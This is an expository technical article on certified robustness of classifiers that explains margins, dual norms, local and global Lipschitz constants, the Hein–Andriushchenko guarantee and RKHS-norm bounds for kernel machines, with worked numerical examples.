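# Lipschitz constants and the distance to the decision boundary: gradient-based regularisation of kernel methods and neural networks

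## What do margin, decision boundary and Lipschitz constant mean?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Engineers use machine learning to fit its parameters to examples with known labels. A classifier is robust at an input if no sufficiently small change to the input alters its decision. The size of the change it can withstand depends on how far the winning class leads its closest rival and how fast that lead can shrink as the input changes. A Lipschitz constant, named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, is an upper limit on how fast the lead can shrink. Gradient-based regularisation is meant to produce classifiers whose lead is large and shrinks slowly.

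The problem first came up in computer security. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, the earliest evasion attacks targeted linear spam filters, and the idea then spread that nonlinear classifiers might be harder to evade. Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, from a 2013 conference). Their attack follows the slope of the classifier's output downhill until the file passes as harmless. A linear detector almost always let a malicious file through after 5 to 10 keywords were added. Some nonlinear detectors resisted longer, but the attack could evade them too. This work did not require changes to be invisible, and the paper's one demonstration on images, which made a linear classifier label a handwritten 3 as a 7, allowed a large total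 change in grey level.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the invisible changes in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make an image network err, and for every image they tried, they found one that is hard to see. On AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising objects in photographs, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, a small network with a test error of 1.54% got every training digit wrong after an average distortion of 0.065 per pixel. Random noise about fifteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

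Changes made to fool one network can also fool another trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and enlarged the changes made for the first to a distortion of 0.1. The second network then misclassified 43% of the changed digits, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size. Theorists are still studying why networks are vulnerable to such small changes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends the finding of vulnerability from networks that someone has attacked to most convolutional networks, which are commonly used for image recognition.

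### Scores, margin and the boundary

An input x is a list of d numbers; for an MNIST digit, d is 784. A classifier for K classes computes one *score* f_j(x) for each class j and predicts the class with the highest score. The *margin* is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. During training, when the true class is known, the margin is instead the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative whenever the classifier is wrong. With only two classes, a single score is enough. Its sign determines the predicted class, and its absolute value is the margin.

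The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. The *boundary distance* of x is the size of the smallest change δ that takes x to this set. Unlike the margin, which is in units of score and takes one run of the classifier to compute, the distance is in units of input, and finding it means solving an optimisation problem: make δ as small as possible, subject to some other class scoring at least as high as the predicted one at x + δ. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, call this problem intractable and note that it is typically non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a δ that is not the smallest.

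The "smallest" change also depends on how size is measured, and three measures are in common use. The 1-norm of a change is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. The 2-norm, or Euclidean norm, is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The infinity-norm is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. For the change (3, −4), these norms are 7, 5 and 4. The smallest change that reaches the boundary alters every pixel a little under the infinity-norm, but under the 1-norm it alters a few pixels a lot, in the extreme case just one. The 1-norm was the natural choice for the PDF files because it counts added keywords.

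Published distances are hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the scale. For example, the MNIST distortion of 0.065 is a root-mean-square change per pixel. Multiplying it by 28, the square root of the number of pixels (784), gives a Euclidean length of about 1.8.

### The linear case, with numbers

The *gradient* g of a score is the list of its slopes, one for each input coordinate. A small input change δ alters the score by about g·δ, the sum of the products of slopes and changes. The largest possible g·δ for a δ of size 1 depends on how size is measured. If every coordinate may move by up to 1 (infinity-norm), the maximum is the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the 1-norm of g. If the total movement across coordinates is 1 (1-norm), the maximum is reached by moving only the steepest coordinate, and it equals the infinity-norm of g. If δ has Euclidean length 1, the maximum is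 the Euclidean length of g. In general, when the p-norm measures input changes, the matching measure for gradients is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, called the *dual norm*.

For a linear classifier this settles the matter. Its score is w·x + b, with a list of weights w and a constant b, and its gradient is w at every input. To reach the boundary, a change must move the score by |w·x + b|. A change of size r moves it by at most r times the dual norm of w, and a change in the best direction moves it by exactly that much. Hence

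boundary distance = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w).

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove the formula for every p from 1 to infinity by growing a ball around x until it touches the boundary. Take w = (3, 4) and an input whose score is 10:

| Norm of the input change | Dual norm of w | Boundary distance | Change that reaches the boundary |
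|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| infinity-norm | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (−1.43, −1.43) |
| 1-norm | 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |

The last row explains why the attack on the linear detector in the PDF experiment kept adding the keyword with the highest weight until it reached the permitted maximum, and then went on to the next.

Doubling w and b raises the score at the same input to 20 and changes the weights to (6, 8), with Euclidean norm 10, but the distance is still 2. The margin and the gradient have both doubled, and the boundary has not moved. Robustness therefore depends on the ratio of the margin to the gradient norm, and neither a large margin nor a small gradient is evidence of it alone. A *gradient penalty* is a term in the training objective that grows with the norm of the gradient with respect to the input. Training can lower this penalty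 simply by shrinking all the scores, unless the rest of the objective keeps the margin up.

With more than two linear scores, the distance to each rival class is the gap in score divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights. The distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these, as Hein and Andriushchenko note, and the nearest class need not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose an input scores 10 for class A, 7 for B and 4 for C, and the difference in weights has dual norm 1 between A and B and 6 between A and C. The distance is then 3 to B and 1 to C, so C is nearer even though B scores higher.

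The formula also suggests why image classifiers are so vulnerable. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that the main cause is that neural networks behave too much like linear functions. If a linear score is 1 and the average absolute weight is 0.01, then with 784 pixels the 1-norm of w is 7.84 and the infinity-norm distance is about 0.13. With 150,528 inputs, as in a 224 by 224 colour image, the distance drops to about 0.0007. The comparison assumes that the score does not grow with the number of pixels, which may not hold for a real classifier.

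Random noise rarely points in these directions, because most of it runs parallel to the boundary. Franceschi and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, random noise must have a Euclidean length on the order of √d times the boundary distance to change the decision with a given small probability. They extend the result to classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the input, and their experiments on deep image networks agree with it. For MNIST, √d is 28, which is consistent with how much noise the digits of Szegedy and colleagues withstood.

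### Lipschitz constants, global and local

Most useful classifiers are nonlinear, so their gradients vary with the input. A *kernel machine* computes each score as a weighted sum of similarities between the input and the training points. With the popular Gaussian kernel, the similarity is 1 when the input equals the training point and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues attacked, is the best-known kernel machine.

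A *neural network* passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. This function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs the scores.

For such functions, the *Lipschitz constant* replaces the fixed slope. It is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) recall in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that L is the largest dual norm of the gradient if the function has a single output and a gradient everywhere. They use slopes in single directions at the kinks of a ReLU network, where no gradient exists.

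The Lipschitz constant is the smallest valid limit, and any larger number is also valid but looser. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, found the value 1 in the literature for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The exact constant is 1/4, so 1 is a valid limit but four times larger than necessary.

The *local Lipschitz constant* is the same quantity taken only over a ball around one input. The sigmoid is steepest at 0, but within distance 1 of the point 5 its slope never exceeds 0.018, about a fourteenth of the global constant. This difference matters for classifiers because, according to Hein and Andriushchenko, an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions and change steeply between classes. The global constant would reflect only the steep zones, even for an input far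 from them.

A prediction depends on the difference between two scores, so the most relevant Lipschitz constant is that of f_c − f_j, where c is the predicted class and j a rival. This is called the *cross-Lipschitz constant*. Adding the same function to all scores can change each score's constant, but it doesn't change the cross-Lipschitz constant or any decision. The decision has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps at the boundary, so a "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose scores are Lipschitz. For a linear classifier with a single score, the constant is the dual norm of w, and the distance formula above is the margin divided by this constant. For a nonlinear classifier, dividing the margin by a local constant gives a lower bound on the distance.

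### Attacks and certificates

An *adversarial attack* is a search for a small input change that alters the decision. If it finds one of size 0.8, then 0.8 is an upper bound on the distance from the input to the boundary, whatever method found the change. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better search might have succeeded. Weng and colleagues therefore object to rating networks by the attacks they withstand, since the rating depends as much on the attack as on the network.

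A *certificate* is a proof that no change up to a certain size, the *certified radius*, alters the decision. The certified radius is therefore a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. If it is 0.3 and the best attack needs a change of 0.8, the true distance lies between the two. A small certified radius does not show that the boundary is close. Similarly, Szegedy and colleagues observed that a small Lipschitz bound rules out adversarial examples, while a large one does not show that any exist. Finding the exact distance takes a lot of computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, cites a proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which rules it out for real-time use on networks of interesting size.

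*Adversarial training* uses an attack at each step to change the training inputs so that they raise the loss, the number that training tries to lower. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed inputs. The aim is to minimise the worst loss within a ball around every training input, but the attack only approximates the worst case, so the procedure yields no guarantee. Brau and colleagues note that one can measure the resulting robustness only with known attacks.

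A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier labels a 3 as an 8 with a certified radius of 0.3, it also labels every image within 0.3 of that one as an 8. A classifier that labels every image "8" has an infinite certified radius at every input but is right on about a tenth of the digits.

The usual measure is therefore *certified robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, 600 of these have a certified radius of at least 0.5, and an attack with changes of up to 0.5 succeeds on 200 of the 950. The certified robust accuracy at 0.5 is then 60%, and the accuracy under this attack is 75%. The share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every change of up to 0.5 lies between these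 two figures, and only a better proof or a better attack can narrow the range.

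## How does a bound on the gradient become a bound on the distance to the boundary?

For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient, which is constant. The gradient of a nonlinear classifier can change on the way to the boundary, so a bound has to cover the gradient at every point that a small change to the input could reach. Which points matter depends on how far away the boundary is, so the argument looks circular. Hein and Andriushchenko solved this problem with a theorem that they present as the first formal robustness guarantee for individual inputs.

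### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a classifier has scores f_1, …, f_K with continuous gradients and predicts class c at an input x. For each rival class j, write g_j = f_c − f_j for the lead of c over j. The lead is positive at x and zero wherever the two classes tie. Let L_j(R) be the largest dual norm that the gradient of g_j takes within distance R of x. This is the cross-Lipschitz constant of c and j on that ball. By Theorem 2.1 of Hein and Andriushchenko, no change smaller than

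α = max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ c of g_j(x) / L_j(R) }

alters the decision. A change of size exactly α can produce a tie, but no rival can overtake c.

To prove this, take any change δ after which some rival j has caught up, so that g_j(x + δ) ≤ 0. The aim is to show that δ cannot be small. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in the lead is the integral of its slope along the straight line from x to x + δ:

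g_j(x + δ) − g_j(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇g_j(x + tδ) · δ dt,

where ∇g_j is the gradient of g_j and t runs from 0 at x to 1 at x + δ. The lead has dropped from g_j(x) to zero or below, so the integral must be −g_j(x) or lower.

Hölder's inequality, the general form of the dual-norm rule for linear scores, limits how low it can be. Applied at every point of the line, it gives

g_j(x) ≤ (p-norm of δ) × (average dual norm of ∇g_j along the line).

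The size of δ is therefore at least the lead divided by this average. We cannot compute the average in advance because the line depends on the unknown δ, so Hein and Andriushchenko replace it with L_j(R), the maximum over the whole ball. This replacement is valid only if the line stays inside the ball. The size of δ is therefore either larger than R or at least g_j(x)/L_j(R), so it is at least the smaller of the two. The bound is capped at R because L_j(R) covers only gradients inside the ball, and the scores might be so steep outside it that the boundary lies just beyond the edge.

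The guarantee must hold against every rival class, so we take the minimum over j. Every R gives a valid bound, so the user can pick the best one. A larger ball contains every point of a smaller one, so as R grows, L_j(R) never falls and the quotient g_j(x)/L_j(R) never rises. The best R is the one that equals the smallest quotient. Hein and Andriushchenko find it by binary search, raising R when it is below the smallest quotient and lowering it when it is above.

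The certified radius can be smaller than the true distance for two reasons. Hölder's inequality gives a worst-case bound, reached only when the gradient lines up with δ, and L_j(R) replaces the gradient norm along the line with its maximum over the ball. If the scores are linear, the certified radius equals the true distance. The gradient of g_j is then w_c − w_j everywhere, so the average of its norm along the line equals the maximum and R can be arbitrarily large, and Hölder's inequality becomes an equality when δ points in the worst direction.

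The condition that gradients be continuous excludes ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at the kinks. Weng and colleagues removed it with a shorter proof that needs no integral. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the lead, then the lead at x + δ is at least g_j(x) − L‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. This lower bound reaches zero when ‖δ‖ = g_j(x)/L, so no smaller change can bring the lead to zero. When L is a local constant, the guaranteed distance is still capped at R. Applied to a single rival class, the same argument gives a guarantee against attacks that target that class.

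Finding L_j(R) exactly is a difficult maximisation, but the guarantee still holds if we replace L_j(R) with any upper bound on it. For kernel machines and neural networks, we can calculate such a bound from the trained weights.

### A worked example

Take a two-class classifier whose input is a single number x. Its score is g(x) = x + x², which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The boundary consists of the points 0 and −1, and the slope of g at x is 1 + 2x.

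At x = 1 the score is 2 and the slope is 3. The steepest point within distance R is the right end of the interval, 1 + R, where the slope is 3 + 2R. Three choices of R give the following bounds:

| R | Largest slope L(R) | 2 / L(R) | Bound: smaller of R and 2 / L(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best choice of R solves R(3 + 2R) = 2, which gives R = 0.5. The true distance is 1, so the certificate covers half of it. It misses the other half entirely because it uses the maximum slope over the ball. From 1 to 0 the slope falls from 3 to 1 and averages 2, and dividing the score by this average gives exactly 1. The certificate instead divides by the slope at 1.5, the steepest point in the ball, which lies on the side away from the boundary.

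A tempting shortcut is to divide the score by the slope at x itself. This first-order estimate treats the classifier as if it were linear. At x = 1 it gives 2/3 ≈ 0.67, which is closer to the truth than the certificate and still below it, because the slope only decreases on the way to the boundary. At other inputs the shortcut fails:

| x | Score | Slope | Certified radius | First-order estimate | True distance |
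|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| −0.4 | −0.24 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.35 | infinite | 0.5 |

At x = −0.4 the curve is nearly flat, so the linear estimate puts the boundary three times too far away. At x = −0.5 the slope is zero and the estimate is infinite, although the boundary is half a unit away on both sides. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance. The certificate avoids this error because it uses the largest slope over a ball that includes steeper points nearby. At x = −0.4, the largest slope within 0.3 is 0.8, so the certified distance is 0.24/0.8 = 0.3.

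This score has no finite global constant, because its slope grows without limit as x grows, so a certificate based on a global constant would be zero at every input. If valid inputs must lie between −1 and 1, the largest slope is 3, and using 3 as the constant gives a certificate of 0.67 at x = 1 but only 0.08 at x = −0.4. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that the local bound can also use the valid range, by taking the maximum over only the part of the ball that contains valid inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. At x = 1 this removes the steep right half of the interval and raises the local certificate from 0.5 to 0.67.

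### One constant for all inputs

When a finite constant does hold over the whole input space, the ball can be as large as one likes and the cap R disappears. The certified radius is then the smallest of the leads g_j(x), each divided by its own global constant. Often, however, engineers know only a single number L for the complete list of scores: if the input changes by δ, the list changes by at most L times the size of δ, with the p-norm as the measure on both sides. In this case the 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues gives the formula

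certified radius = margin / (2^(1/q) L).

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, derives the extra factor from a second use of Hölder's inequality, this time on the scores. The lead f_c − f_j is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The lead therefore changes by at most the q-norm of this second vector times the p-norm of the change in the scores. That q-norm is (1 + 1)^(1/q) = 2^(1/q), because the vector has two entries of size 1.

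| Norm on inputs and scores | Factor 2^(1/q) | Certified radius if margin = 1 and L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 1 | 1 |
| 2-norm | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0.71 |
| infinity-norm | 2 | 0.5 |

The factor depends on how the norm on the scores limits changes to two of them at once. Under the infinity-norm, each score may move by L‖δ‖, so the gap between the winner and the rival can close by up to 2L‖δ‖. Under the 1-norm, the two movements together total at most L‖δ‖. The Euclidean case lies in between, with a factor of √2. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves this by letting a₁ be the drop in the winner's score and a₂ the rise in the rival's, then maximising a₁ + a₂ subject to a₁² + a₂² ≤ (L‖δ‖)². The maximum is √2 L‖δ‖, reached when a₁ and a₂ are equal. With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the smallest score change that closes the gap lowers the winner by 0.5 and raises the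 rival by 0.5. This change has length of about 0.71, so the input must move at least that far.

For a 1-Lipschitz network, where L = 1 by construction, the Euclidean certificate is the margin divided by √2. Brau and colleagues illustrate the effect of this constraint with one photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes. An ordinary 56-layer network, ResNet-56, classified the photograph with a margin of 10.2. When they moved the image in the direction that lowered the margin fastest, the margin fell to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24 for the same kind of picture, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. Its margin was thirty times smaller than the ordinary network's, but its boundary was at least three times farther away. A single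 image is weak evidence of how common such cases are.

### Separate scores or differences of scores

A third way to get a certificate is to bound each score separately. If f_c has Lipschitz constant K_c and f_j has constant K_j, the lead of f_c over f_j shrinks by at most (K_c + K_j)‖δ‖. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) call this bound conservative because it assumes that f_c falls and f_j rises at their maximum rates simultaneously. They replace K_c + K_j with the Lipschitz constant of the difference f_c − f_j.

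How much the replacement gains depends on the angle between the two gradients. Linear scores show this clearly because the Lipschitz constant of their difference is exact. The table uses inputs with two coordinates and measures sizes in the Euclidean norm. Each entry in the last three columns is a valid upper bound on how fast the lead can shrink, so smaller is better.

| Gradients of the two scores | K_c + K_j | √2 L | Constant of the difference |
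|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) and (4, 0), same direction | 9 | 9.06 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), right angle | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0), opposite directions | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three methods agree when the gradients are opposed. When they are at a right angle, the √2 formula is exact, but bounding the scores separately gives a constant 41% too large. When both scores rise together, only bounding their difference gives a useful distance. For a margin of 1, it certifies the true distance of 1, while the other methods certify 0.11. Small constants for the individual scores imply a small constant for the difference, as Hein and Andriushchenko note, but the converse does not hold.

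In many networks, the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores is as easy to bound as the others. The last layer usually computes each score as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. If w_c and w_j are the weight vectors for the two classes and L_sub is a Lipschitz constant for the layers before it, then L_sub times the Euclidean length of w_c − w_j is a Lipschitz constant for the difference. Tsuzuku and colleagues derive both this version and the √2 formula, and use this one in their experiments.

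### Why local constants, and the case against them

Hein and Andriushchenko prefer local constants because the steep zones between classes determine the global one. For example, the score tanh(10x) rises from −1 to 1 and is steep only near the decision boundary at x = 0. Its largest slope is 10, so at x = 1 the global constant certifies a distance of only 0.1, although the true distance is 1. The local theorem certifies 0.83 at the same point, because a ball of that radius around x = 1 does not reach the steepest part of the curve.

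They also compared the two guarantees on networks with one hidden layer between the input and the scores. On average, the guarantee from the global constant was 13% to 69% as large as the local one, depending on the dataset and the regulariser. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

Leino and colleagues disagree, arguing that the steepness is a property of the score and can be removed without changing any decision. In the example, the score x gives the same decisions as tanh(10x), but its global constant is 1 and certifies the exact distance at every input. They prove more generally that if local constants certify every point of a finite set at radius ε, then another classifier makes the same predictions on these points and has a global constant that certifies all of them at the same radius.

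The proof first shows that two certified points with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both and would have both labels. Leino and colleagues then divide the input space into cells by assigning every location to its nearest certified point. The new score grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest boundary between cells with different labels. Every certified point is more than ε from all such boundaries, and the score is equally steep everywhere, so the local and global Lipschitz constants are equal.

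The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but Leino and colleagues concede that training may not find it. They add that an upper bound on the global constant may be too loose to certify anything, even when the true constant is small enough. Measurements by Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest that this looseness was the larger problem for a small image network with ordinary training. Their upper bound on the global constant was about 40 times the steepest gradient they could find anywhere, which was only 1.13 times the steepest gradient near the input. The smallest change that an attack found was 1.82 times the distance certified using the local gradient. After training that took the Lipschitz bound into account, the three factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15.

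These factors are estimates, because a search for steep gradients can miss the steepest one, and is more likely to miss it in the whole input space than in a small ball. Even so, they affect how Hein and Andriushchenko's comparison should be interpreted. Their global figure was also a computed upper bound, the product of one number per layer, so the advantage they found for local constants includes any looseness in that product. Their objection is strongest for networks trained without regard to the global constant.

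The global constant also requires less computation and memory. A local constant has to be computed separately for every input, and during training it takes up memory for every example in a batch. A global constant needs to be computed only once and can then be used for any input and any radius, as *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) points out.

### When the certificate equals the distance

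In the last example, the score x is the distance to the boundary, with a sign that shows the class. This makes it a *signed distance function*, and every two-class classifier has one. For the classifier x + x², it is |x + 0.5| − 0.5, which equals 1 at x = 1 and −0.4 at x = −0.4. The absolute values, 1 and 0.4, are the true distances from the table above, where the theorem certified 0.5 and 0.3.

A signed distance function always has Lipschitz constant 1 in the Euclidean norm. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof. If x and y are in the same class, one can reach the boundary from x by going through y, so the distance from x exceeds that from y by at most the length of x − y. If they are in different classes, the line between them crosses the boundary, so the two distances add up to at most the length of the line. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) concludes more generally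 that, under a mild technical condition, every two-class classifier has a 1-Lipschitz score that makes the same predictions and whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. A Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore does not rule out any shape of boundary, but it is hard to find the right score for it.

Any other 1-Lipschitz score gives a certificate that is too small somewhere. If its gradient is shorter than 1 on the way to the boundary, the score grows more slowly than the distance. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues prove a partial converse in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (2023). If a score is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 in a region around the boundary, the score equals the signed distance near the boundary. Their proof follows the gradient from an input to the boundary. Along this path the score changes by 1 per unit of length, which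 is the fastest possible rate, so the path's length equals the absolute value of the score at the input and no shorter path exists. The nearest boundary point can therefore be computed without a search as x − f(x)∇f(x), where x is the input and f is the score.

The result holds near the boundary but cannot extend to the whole input space unless the score is linear plus a constant, because no other smooth function has a unit gradient everywhere. Any other score with a unit gradient must have a kink or a hole somewhere. In the example, the kink is at −0.5, halfway between the two boundary points, where the nearest boundary point switches from 0 to −1. With more than two classes, the difference between any two scores must have a gradient of length 1. The certified radius is then the margin itself, without the √2.

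Brau, Rossolini and colleagues built networks that meet this condition almost everywhere. The gradient of a score is a product of matrices, one for each layer. If the rows of each matrix are perpendicular and have length 1, the product keeps its length. A ReLU does not preserve length because it multiplies part of the gradient by zero. One of the replacements they use is the absolute value, which preserves length because it multiplies by 1 or −1. In one version of the last layer, the rows are perpendicular and have length 1/√2, so the difference between any two of them has squared length 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. A layer with perpendicular rows cannot have more outputs than inputs, so the network can never widen. They work around this by rearranging blocks of pixels into additional channels.

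To see how close the certificates were to the true distance, they searched for the boundary point nearest to each of about 7,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images per network. They did the same for three 1-Lipschitz networks from earlier work.

| Network | Certificate / distance found, normalised inputs | Certificate / distance found, raw inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| LargeConvNet | 0.44 | 0.46 |
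| LipConvNet5 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Unitary-gradient networks | 0.96 | 0.70 to 0.71 |

The search can miss a nearer boundary point, so the true ratios may be higher than these but not lower. For raw inputs, the measured distance is to the nearest misclassified image with valid pixel values, which can be farther away than the boundary. This may explain why the paper's own networks do less well in the raw-input column.

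A certificate close to the true distance is useful only if that distance is large and the predictions are right. With normalised inputs, the best unitary-gradient network classified 72.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 79.0% for the best competing network. Enlarging the images from 32 to 256 pixels a side raised its accuracy to 78.5% on raw inputs, and on enlarged images it also had the highest certified robust accuracy at every radius tested, up to 0.5. But its radius is measured on the enlarged image. If enlargement copies each pixel into an 8 by 8 block, it multiplies the Euclidean length of any change by 8, so a radius of 0.5 guarantees only 0.0625 on the original image. The competing networks shrank the image back to 32 pixels before classifying it, so their radii need no such conversion.

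Corners in the boundary also limit how tight a certificate can be. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) points out that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their level curves, along which the score stays constant, consist of straight pieces. The points at a fixed distance from a corner form an arc. Suppose one class occupies the quadrant where both coordinates are zero or negative. The score max(x₁, x₂) has Lipschitz constant 1 and represents this boundary exactly. At the input (3, 4) it certifies a radius of 4, but the nearest boundary point is the corner, at distance 5. The unitary-gradient networks are also piecewise linear, so they cannot be exact around such corners either. A network can approximate the arc with many short straight pieces, and *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* gives the need for these pieces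 as one reason why tight Lipschitz certificates require more capacity than the decision boundary alone.

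## How can the boundary distance of a kernel machine be certified?

The theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko turns any upper bound on the slope of the predicted class's lead over another class into a certified radius. For a kernel machine, there are two ways to compute such a bound from the trained weights. The simpler method computes the norm of the score function and applies this one number to every input. The other goes through the training points pair by pair and computes a separate bound around each input.

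### The norm of a score function

The score of a kernel machine is f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x), where the kernel k measures similarity, x₁ to xₙ are the training points and α₁ to αₙ are their weights. With the Gaussian kernel, each function k(x_r, ·) is a bump that peaks at x_r, so the score is a weighted sum of bumps.

The *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS) of a kernel contains all such weighted sums, with peaks anywhere, and the functions that sequences of these sums approach. It has an inner product, which works like the dot product of two lists of numbers. The inner product of the bumps at a and b is the similarity k(a, b), and the inner product of two sums multiplies out term by term. The length of f in this space is its *RKHS norm*, written ‖f‖:

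‖f‖² = Σ_r Σ_s α_r α_s k(x_r, x_s).

A similarity measure is a kernel only if it is symmetric and this double sum is never negative. Kernel machines usually include ‖f‖² in their training objective as a penalty.

The inner product of f with the bump at x is Σ_r α_r k(x_r, x), which equals f(x). This is the *reproducing property*. The *feature map* takes each input x to its bump k(x, ·). The score f(x) is linear in the bump at x even when it is a complicated function of x, and the RKHS norm of f takes the place of the length of the weight vector in a linear classifier.

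### From the norm to a certified radius

By the reproducing property, f(x) − f(y) is the inner product of f with the difference between two bumps. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is Hölder's inequality for the 2-norm, then gives

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ × ‖k(x, ·) − k(y, ·)‖.

The last factor is the *kernel distance* between x and y. It depends only on the kernel, since its square is k(x, x) − 2k(x, y) + k(y, y). Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describes the inequality as a classic result that seems to be folklore.

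For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, the squared kernel distance between inputs at Euclidean distance t is 2 − 2exp(−γt²). This is at most 2γt², because 1 − e^(−u) never exceeds u. The kernel distance is therefore at most √(2γ) t, and the ratio of kernel distance to t approaches √(2γ) as t shrinks to 0. So √(2γ) is the exact Lipschitz constant of the feature map, and the Lipschitz constant of f is at most √(2γ)‖f‖.

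The lead of class c over class j is also a weighted sum of bumps, with the differences between the two classes' weights as its weights. Hence

certified radius = min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / (√(2γ) ‖f_c − f_j‖).

A machine with ten classes has 45 pairs of classes and needs 45 norms.

The Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact only when f points in the same direction as the difference between the two bumps. The bumps of actual inputs form a curved surface in the RKHS, and often no input change moves the bump in the worst direction. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) similarly criticises earlier training methods for guarding against every shift within a ball in feature space, which is often over-conservative.

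### A one-dimensional example

For example, setting γ = 0.5 makes √(2γ) = 1. The two-class score h(x) = k(x, 1) − k(x, −1) has a positive bump at 1 and a negative one at −1, and its decision boundary is at 0. At x = 1, the score is 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.865 and the distance to the boundary is 1.

The squared RKHS norm is 1 − 2e^(−2) + 1 ≈ 1.73, so ‖h‖ ≈ 1.32 and the certified radius is 0.66. The true global Lipschitz constant is the slope at 0, 2e^(−1/2) ≈ 1.21, which gives a certified radius of 0.71. The RKHS norm overestimates this constant by only 8%. Using the exact local constant increases the radius to 0.76, because a ball of that radius around 1 extends only to 0.24, where the slope is 1.14.

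The radius of 0.66 uses the linear upper bound √(2γ) t on the kernel distance, but the actual distance grows more slowly. Solving ‖h‖√(2 − 2exp(−γt²)) = 0.865 for t instead gives a certified radius of 0.70 and requires no further information about the classifier.

### A local bound from pairs of training points

Hein and Andriushchenko bound the local constant of a Gaussian kernel machine in the 2-norm. Let β_r be the weight of training point x_r in the lead. The squared length of the lead's gradient at a point y is

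4γ² Σ_r Σ_s β_r β_s (y − x_r)·(y − x_s) k(x_r, y) k(x_s, y).

The point y may lie anywhere within R of the input x. Their Lemma 2.1 gives the largest and smallest values that the dot product can take in this ball, and does the same for the product of the two similarities. Let S be the length of 2x − x_r − x_s, which is twice the distance from x to the midpoint between the two training points. The dot product is then at most

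(x − x_r)·(x − x_s) + RS + R²,

and it reaches this value at the point of the ball farthest from the midpoint. The product of the similarities is largest at the point nearest to the midpoint.

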